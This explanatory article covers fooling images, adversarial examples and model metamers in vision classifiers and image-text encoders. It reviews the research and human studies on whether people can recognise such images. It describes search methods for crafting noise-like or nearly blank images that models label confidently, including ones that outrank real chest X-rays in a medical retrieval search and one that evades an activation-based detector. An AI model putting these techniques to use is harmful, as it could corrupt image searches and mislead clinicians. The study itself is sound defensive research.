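# Images and sounds that neural networks recognise and people do not

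## How an input can drive a network and mean nothing to a person

Neural networks that label photographs or recognise speech sometimes respond to noise much as they respond to a picture of a dog or a recorded word. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, by making small adjustments over a large collection of examples. Since 2014 researchers have used computer search to build images and sounds that people perceive as speckle or hiss, but that such a network labels with near certainty, or that produce the same activity inside it as a real photograph or spoken word. Computer scientists study these inputs as a problem of reliability and security, and neuroscientists study them because the same networks are their leading models of human sight and hearing.

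Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that look like the static on an untuned television. AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, labelled them as familiar objects, such as a motorcycle, with over 99% confidence. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-second sound that resembles noise. A speech-recognition network assigns it the same word as a clear recording of someone reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the activations deep inside the network are nearly the same for both.

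Neural networks can confidently label a patch of static as an object. This mistake is odd because a person forced to name an object in the static would guess without conviction, and one might expect a classifier to spread its confidence thinly over all 1,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, because a similar evolutionary method had produced some when people did the selecting.

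### Stages, scores and embeddings

A network does its arithmetic in stages. Each stage takes in the numbers from the stage before and puts out new ones. Each of these numbers is the activation of one unit, and "the activations of a stage" means all of them at that depth. In a classifier, the last stage holds one score for each label. A formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 100%:

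confidence in label k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all labels

Confidence compares a label's score with the scores of the other labels, so it doesn't measure how much an image resembles anything. A label can reach nearly 100% because its own score is high or because every other score is low. According to *How neural networks build up their understanding of images*, lowering the other scores is often the easier way to raise a label's confidence.

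Other networks, called encoders, have no fixed list of labels. They represent each input by an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Two embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as an arrow. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP puts photographs and sentences in the same space, so a picture of a spaniel should lie close to the words "a photo of a spaniel". DINOv3 learned from images alone. Search engines rank pictures by these similarities, assuming that a high number means related content. The raw numbers can mislead a newcomer, because even a photograph and a matching caption can score well below 1. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to compare real photographs with the captions of their categories,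 and the average similarity was only 0.27. A plain white square scored 0.18.

The last idea is invariance. A system is invariant to a change in its input if its response stays the same. Recognising a dog in sun or shade, or a word from any speaker, depends on this. A network can be invariant to a change at one stage but not at an earlier one. In a network that only passes numbers forward, if two inputs produce identical activations at one stage, every later stage also responds to them identically, so invariance can only accumulate from stage to stage.

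Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, use pre-images to describe which inputs a network treats alike. The pre-image of an input x at a given stage is the set of all inputs that produce the same activations there as x does. The set of inputs that share all of x's label scores is larger, and the set that share only its winning label is larger still. So saying that a network treats two images the same can be a strong claim or a weak one, depending on whether they share activations, label scores or only the winning label.

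### Searching over inputs

Training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights. The searches behind these images and sounds do the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The standard method starts from a blank or random input, calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect some target number, and moves all the pixels a little in the helpful direction. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

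x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the input, a the activation to increase and η the step size. After many repetitions the search settles on an input that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere.

This needs access to the network's internals, but cruder searches need only its output. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a black square, changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in the target label. 50,000 tries per label were enough to fool modern classifiers. The evolutionary searches of 2014 also used only the confidences.

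Researchers have pointed such searches at three different targets, and discussions of the results often run them together.

The best-known searches look for an input that gives a label high confidence. A successful search produces a fooling image, which people cannot recognise but the network labels with high confidence. The image needs only the features that the network uses to distinguish "motorcycle" from the other 999 labels, so it need not show a whole motorcycle.

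A search can also maximise the activation of a single unit, or the similarity of an embedding to a target. This is usually called activation maximisation, and it tends to produce stronger responses than natural inputs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an extreme case from a model that predicts brain activity. The predicted response of a face-selective brain area was about four times as strong for an optimised stimulus as for a photograph of a face.

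Matching is a different task. Here the researcher records the activations A that a natural image or sound produces at a chosen stage, and then alters a patch of noise until its own activations A′ come as close to A as possible. Feather and colleagues minimised

‖A − A′‖ ÷ ‖A‖

that is, the size of the mismatch relative to the size of the original activations. The result is a model metamer. It drives the model as the natural input does, and no harder. The match is never perfect, but the search aims at zero difference where the other two aim at as much as they can get.

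At the chosen stage, a metamer produces almost the same activations as an ordinary photograph, so a check for unusual activity at that stage or later would find very little. This makes a network's response to a metamer much harder to excuse than its response to a fooling image, which could be explained by the search having pushed the network far outside the range where it works reliably.

### A detector small enough to work by hand

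A grey image has 10,000 pixels, each set to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A detector for "dog" multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, scattered with no visible pattern. On the grey image, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the score is 0. If 999 other labels also score 0, the confidence in "dog" is one in a thousand.

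Now raise each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and lower each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Every pixel adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score. There are 10,000 of them, so the score rises to 10. With the other labels still at 0, the confidence in "dog" is

exp(10) ÷ (exp(10) + 999) ≈ 22,026 ÷ 23,025 ≈ 96%

The picture now consists of pixels at 0.4 and 0.6 in no apparent order. It is grey speckle.

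The speckle adds the full 10 points only if the change to each pixel has the same sign as that pixel's weight. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. The two pictures look alike to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a shift of size ε in each of n inputs, matched in sign to weights of average size m, changes the score by ε × m × n. The change to each pixel can therefore be tiny if there are enough pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and at the same average weight a shift of less than 0.007 in each would add the same 10 points.

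The detector is linear, so the shift adds 10 points to "dog" whatever the starting image. Adding it to a grey square makes a fooling image. If the shift is too faint to see, adding it to a photograph of a cat makes an adversarial example, which is a natural input changed so slightly that people see no difference, although the model's answer changes. Goodfellow and colleagues made one from a photograph for GoogLeNet, a much deeper network, using a shift of 0.007.

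A trained linear detector that separates handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% once every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that increased the error. To a person, the pattern of shifts looked unrelated to 3s and 7s. So the toy model's scattered weights are fairly realistic, at least for linear models. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks are less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones, which contradicts the idea that they are linear near a given photograph. The toy model proves that many small changes can add up to a confident label without forming a recognisable picture, but not that deep networks fail for that reason.

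A second toy model shows where metamers come from. It replaces the single detector with ten, each with its own 10,000 weights, so the stage reduces 10,000 pixels to 10 numbers. A change to the image leaves all ten numbers unchanged if it satisfies ten equations, one for each detector. Each equation rules out at most one independent direction of change, so the image can change in at least 9,990 independent directions, by any amount the pixel range allows, without changing the ten numbers.

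To make a metamer of a dog photograph for this stage, we can start with random speckle and change it along at most ten directions, until its ten numbers match the photograph's. The other 9,990 directions stay random. The resulting image produces the same activations at this stage as the photograph does, but it looks like the speckle we started with.

This is not pathological in itself. Human colour vision works the same way, which is where the word "metamer" comes from. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, 2020) writes it as r = Bx, where x is the light's energy at many wavelengths, B is a matrix that sums what the receptors absorb, and r is the few responses that result. Two physically different lights with the same r look the same colour. Every system that reduces a large input to a small output discards information, but a network may not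 discard the same information as a person. The algebra guarantees that the 9,990 directions exist, but it doesn't determine whether a step along one of them looks to a person like a change of lighting or like the dog disappearing.

### Four sets of stimuli

Feather and colleagues used four sets to turn this into something testable. Fix a reference, such as one photograph of a dog, and a stage of the model. Then consider

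- the human class set: everything people would put in the same category as the reference;
- the human metamer set: everything people could not tell apart from the reference;
- the model class set: everything the model gives the same label as the reference;
- the model metamer set: everything that produces the same activations at the chosen stage.

The human metamer set lies inside the human class set, because people cannot sort two things differently if they cannot tell them apart. The same is true of the model's sets. But a human set need not contain the model's set or lie inside it, and the two best-known failures are different kinds of mismatch between them.

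An adversarial example is inside the human metamer set but outside the model class set, so people see no difference from the original but the model classifies it differently. An unrecognisable model metamer is inside the model metamer set but outside the human class set. The model's stage responds to it as it does to the original, but people no longer see a dog. Jacobsen and colleagues described the first failure as too much sensitivity to changes that do not matter, and the second as too much invariance to changes that do.

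Like a metamer, a fooling image receives a label from the model that people would not give it. But its activations need not match those of any natural image at any stage of the network, so it is weaker evidence of invariance, though still good evidence of misplaced confidence.

Feather and colleagues applied a lenient test. They asked whether people would put a metamer in the same category as its reference, so a metamer of a dog passes even if it looks like a different dog. People could nearly always tell the two apart, but a network trained only to name objects does not need to preserve everything a person can see. If a model shares human invariances for a task, people should put all its metamers, from every stage, in the same category as the reference. Passing the test does not prove that a model shares those invariances, because a model that merely copied its input would also pass, without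 explaining anything about vision.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that loses no information until its last step, so they could run it backwards. Its final description of an image consists of 1,000 label scores and a much larger remainder that plays no role in the label. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another, ran the network in reverse, and got an image that looked like the second photograph but had exactly the label scores of the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, close to that of a common standard model. A gradient search found the same weakness in a conventional network, though the matches were only approximate. Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately gave their images other content, whereas Feather's metamer search starts from noise and has no target appearance, and this difference matters for interpreting the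 images.

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which generates such examples while the network is learning and trains the network on them with the labels a person would give. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained without adversarial examples is called a standard model.

In terms of the sets, perfect robustness means that the human metamer set lies wholly inside the model class set. The model metamer set may still extend outside the human class set. For example, a program that labels every input "dog" has no adversarial examples, because no change alters its answer, yet every image is a metamer of every other for that program. Conversely, a stage that copies its input exactly has no unrecognisable metamers, but a fragile detector like the one above can still use its output. Whether adversarial training helps with metamers in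 practice therefore has to be tested, and experiments show that it helps only partly.

A related kind of invariance can also do harm. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to handwritten digits that made human labellers see a different digit but left the model's answer the same. These examples preserve only the model's label, not the activations of a stage, so they are not metamers. One of the models had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it off the correct label. On examples that a program had altered within that limit, the model agreed with people 60% of the time. On examples altered by hand, it agreed 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The guarantee held throughout and caused the problem, because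 a change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to turn some digits into others, and the model was bound to give the old answer.

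## Noise-like images that classifiers and encoders accept

Nguyen and colleagues also started with handwritten digits. In 2014 they ran a computer search that could alter the picture in any way, and they scored each result only by the classifier's confidence.

### Evolving pictures for a classifier

They used an evolutionary algorithm, which copies images, alters the copies at random and keeps those that score best. Most such algorithms work towards one goal at a time, but theirs, MAP-Elites, kept an archive of the best image so far for each label. At each step it altered a copy of an archived image and ran the result through the network. If the network gave the new image a higher confidence for any label than it had given the image archived under that label, the new image replaced the archived one. An image archived under "lizard" could therefore have a descendant archived under "baseball".

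The search stored images in two ways. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values. These start as random noise, and each changes independently of its neighbours, so the picture tends to keep looking like static. The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small program that combines simple functions to compute a pixel's colour from its coordinates. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left half mirror the right, and a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can change the whole picture, and the results are regular, with stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs.

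CPPNs offered hope of recognisable pictures because visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used them to breed some, by choosing the images they liked. AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the breeder had given.

The first experiments used LeNet, a small network that misread fewer than 1% of the test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, every run of the direct search had produced static within 50 generations that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPNs reached the same confidence after a few generations. Their images were also unreadable, but images for the same digit often shared features across 50 separate runs. Those for 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those for 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

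AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of direct search, the median confidence over the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, though 45 labels reached 99%. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A user could not have told the CPPN patterns from correctly labelled photographs by confidence alone.

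The patterned images do contain clues to their labels. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence in many of the images fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to it. They concluded that the network had learned small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure.

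This complicates the best-known version of the result, that networks recognise objects in static. The high median comes from patterns that share features with the objects they are labelled as. Pure static fooled AlexNet for fewer than one label in twenty. Nguyen and colleagues also judged by eye that the images were unrecognisable, without running a test with people. They acknowledged that a viewer who knows the label can often find features of the object in the patterns and in some of the static.

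The CPPN search was least successful with dog and cat labels, of which ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet, has well over a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network may have learned dogs and cats better because it had seen so many of them. Alternatively, the softmax formula may have been the obstacle, because a pattern that raises the score of one breed also raises the scores of similar breeds, and softmax divides the confidence among them. If the second explanation is right, the network could have low confidence in "Japanese spaniel" while still responding very strongly to the image as "some kind of dog".

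### Training on the fooling images

An obvious remedy is to give fooling images their own label and train the network again. Nguyen and colleagues did this repeatedly for digits. In each round, they evolved patterned images to fool the current network, added them to an eleventh class, and trained a new network on the enlarged collection.

Retraining the networks on fooling images barely helped. By the fifteenth network, these images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the median confidence for newly evolved ones was still 99.15%. The median fell below 97% for only two of the fourteen retrained networks, to 72.52% and 76.13%, and both times it was back above 97% for the next network.

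On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. This required 9,000 fooling images in the new class, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. Without that imbalance, retraining didn't prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. Consistent with this, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had learned what CPPN pictures look like in general, which would give little protection against images made in some other way.

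### A few pixels on a plain background

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, tested whether a network would respond to a picture with none of the clues found in the patterned images. They used images of a single flat colour with a few altered pixels, and chose the position and colour of each altered pixel with an evolutionary search. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes.

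VGG16, a common convolutional network, assigned the label "plane" 0% confidence for a plain black square and 99% after a search altered five pixels. Starting from black, the same search worked for all ten labels, with an average confidence of 99% for each. On blue, it failed to produce a "car" even with 125 altered pixels, but a gradient search that matched the activations of a real car photograph, and could alter more pixels, succeeded.

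Kumano and colleagues also worked out when such images must exist for a linear classifier with two classes. To reach confidence M, the score of one class must exceed the other by ln(M ÷ (1 − M)), which is about 2.2 for 90%. Take a black image and turn k pixels up to full brightness R. The best lead available is

lead = R × (sum of the k largest weight differences)

where a weight difference is a pixel's weight for the first class minus its weight for the second. The grey-speckle detector described earlier shows how much this asks. All its weights had size 0.01, so five white pixels on black would add only 0.05 to the score. A sparse image needs a few pixels with far more influence than the average, whereas speckle gets by on many pixels with very little influence each. The two kinds of fooling image therefore exploit different properties, at least in linear models.

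Almost all the five-pixel images failed against ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, where five pixels are about 0.01% of the picture. But a much longer search, using ten pixels on a grey background, produced an image that the network classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. Kumano and colleagues relied on their own judgement that the images contained nothing recognisable, though that is hard to dispute for five dots on a black square.

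### Modern classifiers and a simpler search

In *SPOOF*, published in December 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment to see how later networks would fare. They ran both kinds of evolution on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them together. They first used the original settings, which allowed an average of 2,000 trial images per label for CPPNs and 8,000 for direct evolution, and then ran a longer version with 50,000 per label for both.

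They added the greedy search described earlier, which starts with a black canvas, changes one colour value at a time and keeps only the changes that raise confidence in the target label. It ran for the same 50,000 trials per label, but without a population of images or an archive.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN evolution, original length: median confidence | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
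| CPPN evolution, longer: median confidence | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct evolution, original length: median confidence | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct evolution, longer: median confidence | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Greedy search: median confidence | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Greedy search: mean confidence | 75.42% | 79.53% | 99.41% |
| Greedy search: labels fooled | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |
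| Greedy search: pixels changed | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

The AlexNet column changes the meaning of the 2014 result. At the original length, direct evolution again did poorly, with a median of 25.89%, but with about six times as many trials it reached 99.91%. The first search had stopped too early to show that AlexNet accepts static for most labels. So even if the network is responding to real clues in the patterned images, it also accepts images without such patterns.

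Newer networks were not consistently harder to fool. ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with static, and the greedy search needed only 13,700 trials per label to bring its median confidence to 95%. ResNet-50 was the most resistant to the evolutionary search. The comparison included only one transformer, so it can't show whether transformers in general are more vulnerable.

The medians slightly overstate the greedy search's success. On AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mean confidence is about 20 points lower because a minority of labels stayed far below the rest. The share of labels fooled is also a loose measure. Direct evolution at its original length fooled ResNet-50 on 81.34% of labels with a median confidence of only 28.67%, so a label can evidently count as fooled at low confidence.

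Gupta and colleagues then repeated the retraining test. They used 12,000 images to add a class of fooling images to each classifier and trained it again. ResNet-50 became nearly immune to direct evolution, with median confidence falling from 79.51% to 2.60%. The greedy search still reached 99.72% against the retrained ResNet-50, while changing 1.74% of the pixels. Retraining hardly affected direct evolution on the other two networks, and ViT-B/16 gave slightly higher confidence than before.

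Two details weaken the conclusion that retraining is futile. The greedy search had 150,000 trials per label against the retrained networks, three times as many as before. Gupta and colleagues also retrained only the final layer. If the earlier layers already give a speckled canvas and a photograph similar activations, a new final layer will struggle to tell them apart. When Nguyen and colleagues trained all of AlexNet for about ten days, the median for CPPN images fell to 11.7%. Changing only AlexNet's last layer left it at 83.97%. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that it matters how much of the network is retrained.

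Nobody outside the research team judged these images either. This is a small gap in the evidence for a canvas that remains more than 96% black, but a larger one for dense images, where a faint shape might survive in the noise. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested such a case by changing photographs by at least a set distance while keeping the classifier's original label. Small CIFAR-10 photographs became coloured noise, and the classifier still gave the right label with about 100% confidence. A pilot with five people supported the claim that people recognised the images much less well than the classifier did.

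Borji also tested the altered photographs on a second network that had not been used to make them. It still classified 48.5% correctly, compared with roughly 15% when random noise of the same size replaced the designed changes. The images therefore kept more of the original object than their appearance suggests. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that compared internal activations with those of normal photographs caught all of them, until Borji changed the search to evade it as well.

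### One image for many captions

A classifier has to divide its confidence among a fixed set of labels, which might explain why fooling images work on it. That explanation would not apply to CLIP and other encoders, which return an embedding that need not lie close to any particular caption.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that would match many captions at once. The name refers to master fingerprints, synthetic prints that match the stored prints of many different people. Their search minimised

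loss(x) = − min over captions c of cos(x, c)

where cos(x, c) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image x and caption c. The minimum picks out the caption that the image currently matches worst, so every step works on the weakest match. An average would have allowed an excellent match with a few captions to hide failures on the others.

They expected this to work because of CLIP's modality gap, the separation between the regions that its image and text embeddings occupy. Because of this gap, even a photograph and a fitting caption have a similarity score far below 1, which leaves room for other images to score higher. An image unlike any photograph might be closer to every caption in a group than the right photograph is to any one of them.

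Freiberger and colleagues first tested CLIP with the titles and painters of ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, and random noise scored at most 0.18. A gradient search that began with noise produced one image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. A second search had no access to CLIP's weights and adjusted the input of an image generator instead. Its image scored about 0.33 with most of the titles, slightly higher than the paintings. Freiberger and colleagues judged that neither image shows anything people would recognise, but they did not test this with viewers. A third search made limited changes to an existing picture and scored between 0.45 and 0.49. Its result still looks like a picture with some odd artefacts, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to noise.

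The next test targeted 25 ImageNet labels. The image from the gradient search scored higher than 99.92% of the real test photographs in those classes, and the image made without access to the weights beat 97.92%. On the other 975 labels, they outscored an average of 87.3% and 74.02% of the photographs. Many of those labels are close in meaning to the targets. When Freiberger and colleagues aimed an image at half of the terms under "dog" or "musical instrument", it scored almost as well on most of the other half. So the search had found a structure organised by meaning in CLIP's embedding space, although the image means nothing to a viewer.

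To test the role of the modality gap, they shifted the two groups of embeddings towards each other, by little enough to preserve most of CLIP's accuracy. The gradient-search image, which had beaten 99.92% of photographs, now beat 3.2%, but a new search against the shifted model found an image that beat 63.2%. Narrowing the gap made the search harder but didn't stop it, as one would expect if the gap is part of the cause.

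Retraining had much the same result as it did for the digits. Freiberger and colleagues trained CLIP to match noise and fooling images with a special token. Scores for the old fooling image then dropped well below those of real photographs, but a newly made one scored about as high as the photographs.

### Nearly blank images

Those images cover the whole canvas with detail. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, a sequel to *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues applied the one-pixel search to encoders and left almost the whole canvas white. Each image had a single target. For CLIP, the target was either a sentence, such as "a photo of a Irish water spaniel", or the average embedding of five captions for one Flickr30k photograph. DINOv3 doesn't take text input, so its target was the average embedding of 50 photographs from one ImageNet class.

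The search now kept a change only if it raised the similarity to the target, and each value could change only once. After 50,000 trials, the CLIP images for ImageNet labels differed from plain white in an average of 0.29% of their 150,528 colour values, or roughly 440. For DINOv3 the average was 0.61%.

To test whether the result was specific to its target, Gupta and colleagues compared each image with 1,000 possible targets and checked which was closest.

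| Encoder and targets | White canvas | Real photographs | Nearly blank image | Intended target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet labels | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 94.1% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet classes | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 85.8% |

The middle three columns give mean cosine similarity to the target. With CLIP, the nearly blank images matched their captions better than real photographs did, by a wide margin for ImageNet labels and a narrow one for Flickr30k. With DINOv3, the photographs had a higher mean similarity (0.58 versus 0.54) but a lower median (0.61 versus 0.64). The photographs had an advantage in the DINOv3 comparison because the target was their average.

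DINOv3 learned from images alone, so it has no separate region for text and no modality gap, yet the search succeeded for most targets. The gap therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may still make CLIP's captions unusually easy targets. When Gupta and colleagues targeted images instead of captions in CLIP, the intended target ranked first for only 27.8% of ImageNet classes.

The effect depends on which values change and to what. Gupta and colleagues made control images with the same number of changed values, but at random positions and with random colours. The intended target came first 0.1% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance among 1,000 candidates. For CLIP with ImageNet labels, the random dots lowered the similarity from 0.18 for the white canvas to 0.14.

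Success also depends on the starting canvas. The success rate for CLIP on ImageNet labels fell from 94.1% to 35.3% when the search started from black, and to 0.1% when it started from random pixels. Gupta and colleagues suggest that dense noise drowns out a sparse signal. But the gradient search of Freiberger and colleagues also started from random noise, and it found some of the highest scores on record for CLIP. Changing one value at a time seems to be too weak a method to succeed from there.

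Gupta and colleagues blended each nearly blank image into a matching photograph in 100 steps, pixel by pixel. The similarity often dropped sharply at first and recovered only as the photograph took over, and some mixtures scored lower than either image alone. The dots' contribution therefore doesn't add to the photograph's, although it should if the dots were a faint sketch of the target, too sparse for people to make out.

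Gupta and colleagues go further and describe the images as sitting in isolated pockets, away from natural images. The blend with a photograph is weak evidence for this, because it follows only one straight line between the two images, and the match score might not dip along other routes. The score may also dip simply because the images are fragile. On a sample of 64 CLIP images for ImageNet labels, ordinary JPEG compression cut the rate of first-place matches from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping to the central 90% of the picture cut it to 4.7%. A photograph laid over the dots would disturb them at least as much. The evolved images of 2014 were more robust to cropping, since AlexNet's confidence in them was averaged over ten crops. Hardly any of the nearly blank images work on an encoder other than the one they were made for.

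These images can still outrank real pictures in searches that use the encoder that produced them. The 94.1% figure is for matching an image to its caption, whereas an image search matches a caption to the best of many images. Gupta and colleagues added their 1,000 CLIP images to the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet and searched for each label in turn. The nearly blank image came first for 32.1% of the labels. To come first, it had to beat every other image in the collection, which is much harder than beating the average photograph.

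They tested no viewers, so the claim that the images contain nothing recognisable rests on inspection. The images are sparse, which makes the claim easy to check, as it was with the black canvases.

The last experiment used BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained to match medical images with text. Gupta and colleagues took 500 chest X-rays from the Open-i collection, along with the radiologists' written findings, and built a nearly black image for each report by changing about 1% of the pixels. These images had a mean similarity of 0.51 to the reports, compared with 0.41 for the actual X-rays, and the synthetic image scored higher than the real X-ray for 91.2% of the reports. On a second set of 500 X-rays with captions from published articles, both kinds of image averaged about 0.45, and the synthetic image scored higher for 55.2% of the captions. The match was less selective than in CLIP. The intended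 text ranked first among 500 for 45.6% of the synthetic images in the first set and 51.4% in the second.

In one search for X-rays matching a report that mentioned fluid around the lung, a nearly black image ranked above all 500 real X-rays. Gupta and colleagues gave the image to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked it to confirm that this was a lung X-ray. The model replied that it was a black image with no diagnostic content. The researchers had tried several wordings of the request, so this is an illustration, not a measured success rate. The reply was correct, but the user still had no X-ray to look at, because the search had passed on only its top result.

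## Whether people can guess what the network sees

The claim that people see nothing in these images has rested mostly on the judgement of the researchers who made them. Nguyen and colleagues described some of theirs as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing this on other people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the claim on 1,800 people recruited online.

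### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants then saw the pictures that had produced those surprising answers and guessed what the answers were.

The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. People saw each image above two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They tended to prefer the random label for only three images.

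A random label is often easy to reject. One of the images is a round golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel, and anyone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can decide by colour alone. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second-ranked label, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement with AlexNet fell to 62%.

Two more groups saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and the other answered the question "What is this?". Both matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for random guessing. Since the instructions made so little difference, people may just have picked the label each image looked most like, without reasoning about the machine.

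Zhou and Firestone reversed the task for the images that resemble television static. People saw a label with five photographs of the object and picked the best match from eight static images that stayed on the screen. They agreed with the network 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Scores rose over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone attributed to practice. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that reanalysed their public data, suggests that the rise came instead from people being able to rule out images they had already used. Zhou and Firestone also mention that a close look at the static images reveals a small object, often in the centre.

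The last three experiments used altered versions of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture. The result for digits is the weakest. According to the blog post, people mostly answered "8", whatever the network's answer had been.

| Task | People analysed | Chance | Mean agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
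|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, random alternative | 185 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Patterned images, AlexNet's second choice | 181 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 161 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Static images, pick one of eight | 167 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
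| Altered digits, nine options | 164 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, random alternative | 195 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| Textured 3D objects, random alternative | 368 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

Except in the first experiment, Zhou and Firestone reported the last two columns and not the mean. The means come from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), in which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

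They objected to how Zhou and Firestone defined "above chance." Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will get one match on average, so two matches put a person above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this rule, 45% of people who guessed without seeing the images would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on half of the images or more.

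### How a few easy images can carry the average

Suppose that six of the 48 images are so clear that 60% of people pick the network's label, and that the other 42 mean nothing to anyone, so people hit the network's label one time in 48. The mean agreement is

(6 × 60% + 42 × 2.1%) ÷ 48 ≈ 9.3%

This is more than four times chance and close to the 10% that Zhou and Firestone's participants achieved, although people cannot recognise seven out of eight images. About 99% of the participants score above chance, because almost everyone will recognise at least two of the six easy images.

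The real data were somewhat less lopsided than the example. In the example, about half of the images would score above chance, because some of the 42 meaningless ones would do so by luck. In the experiments, about 80% scored above chance, so many images must have carried a weak hint.

Dujmović and colleagues found much the same when they went through the images one by one. A few, such as the "chainlink fence", simply show the thing they are labelled as. Others have features that fit the label but also fit many others, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48 images, they put agreement between people and AlexNet at or below chance. On average, AlexNet's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular answer, and for at least three-quarters of the images another answer was the most popular.

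Firestone, who reviewed the paper for the journal, noted that agreement was numerically above chance for 39 of the 48 images. So 12 of the 21 images without statistically significant agreement were presumably still slightly above chance, which makes the figure of 21 weaker evidence against people's ability to guess than it seems.

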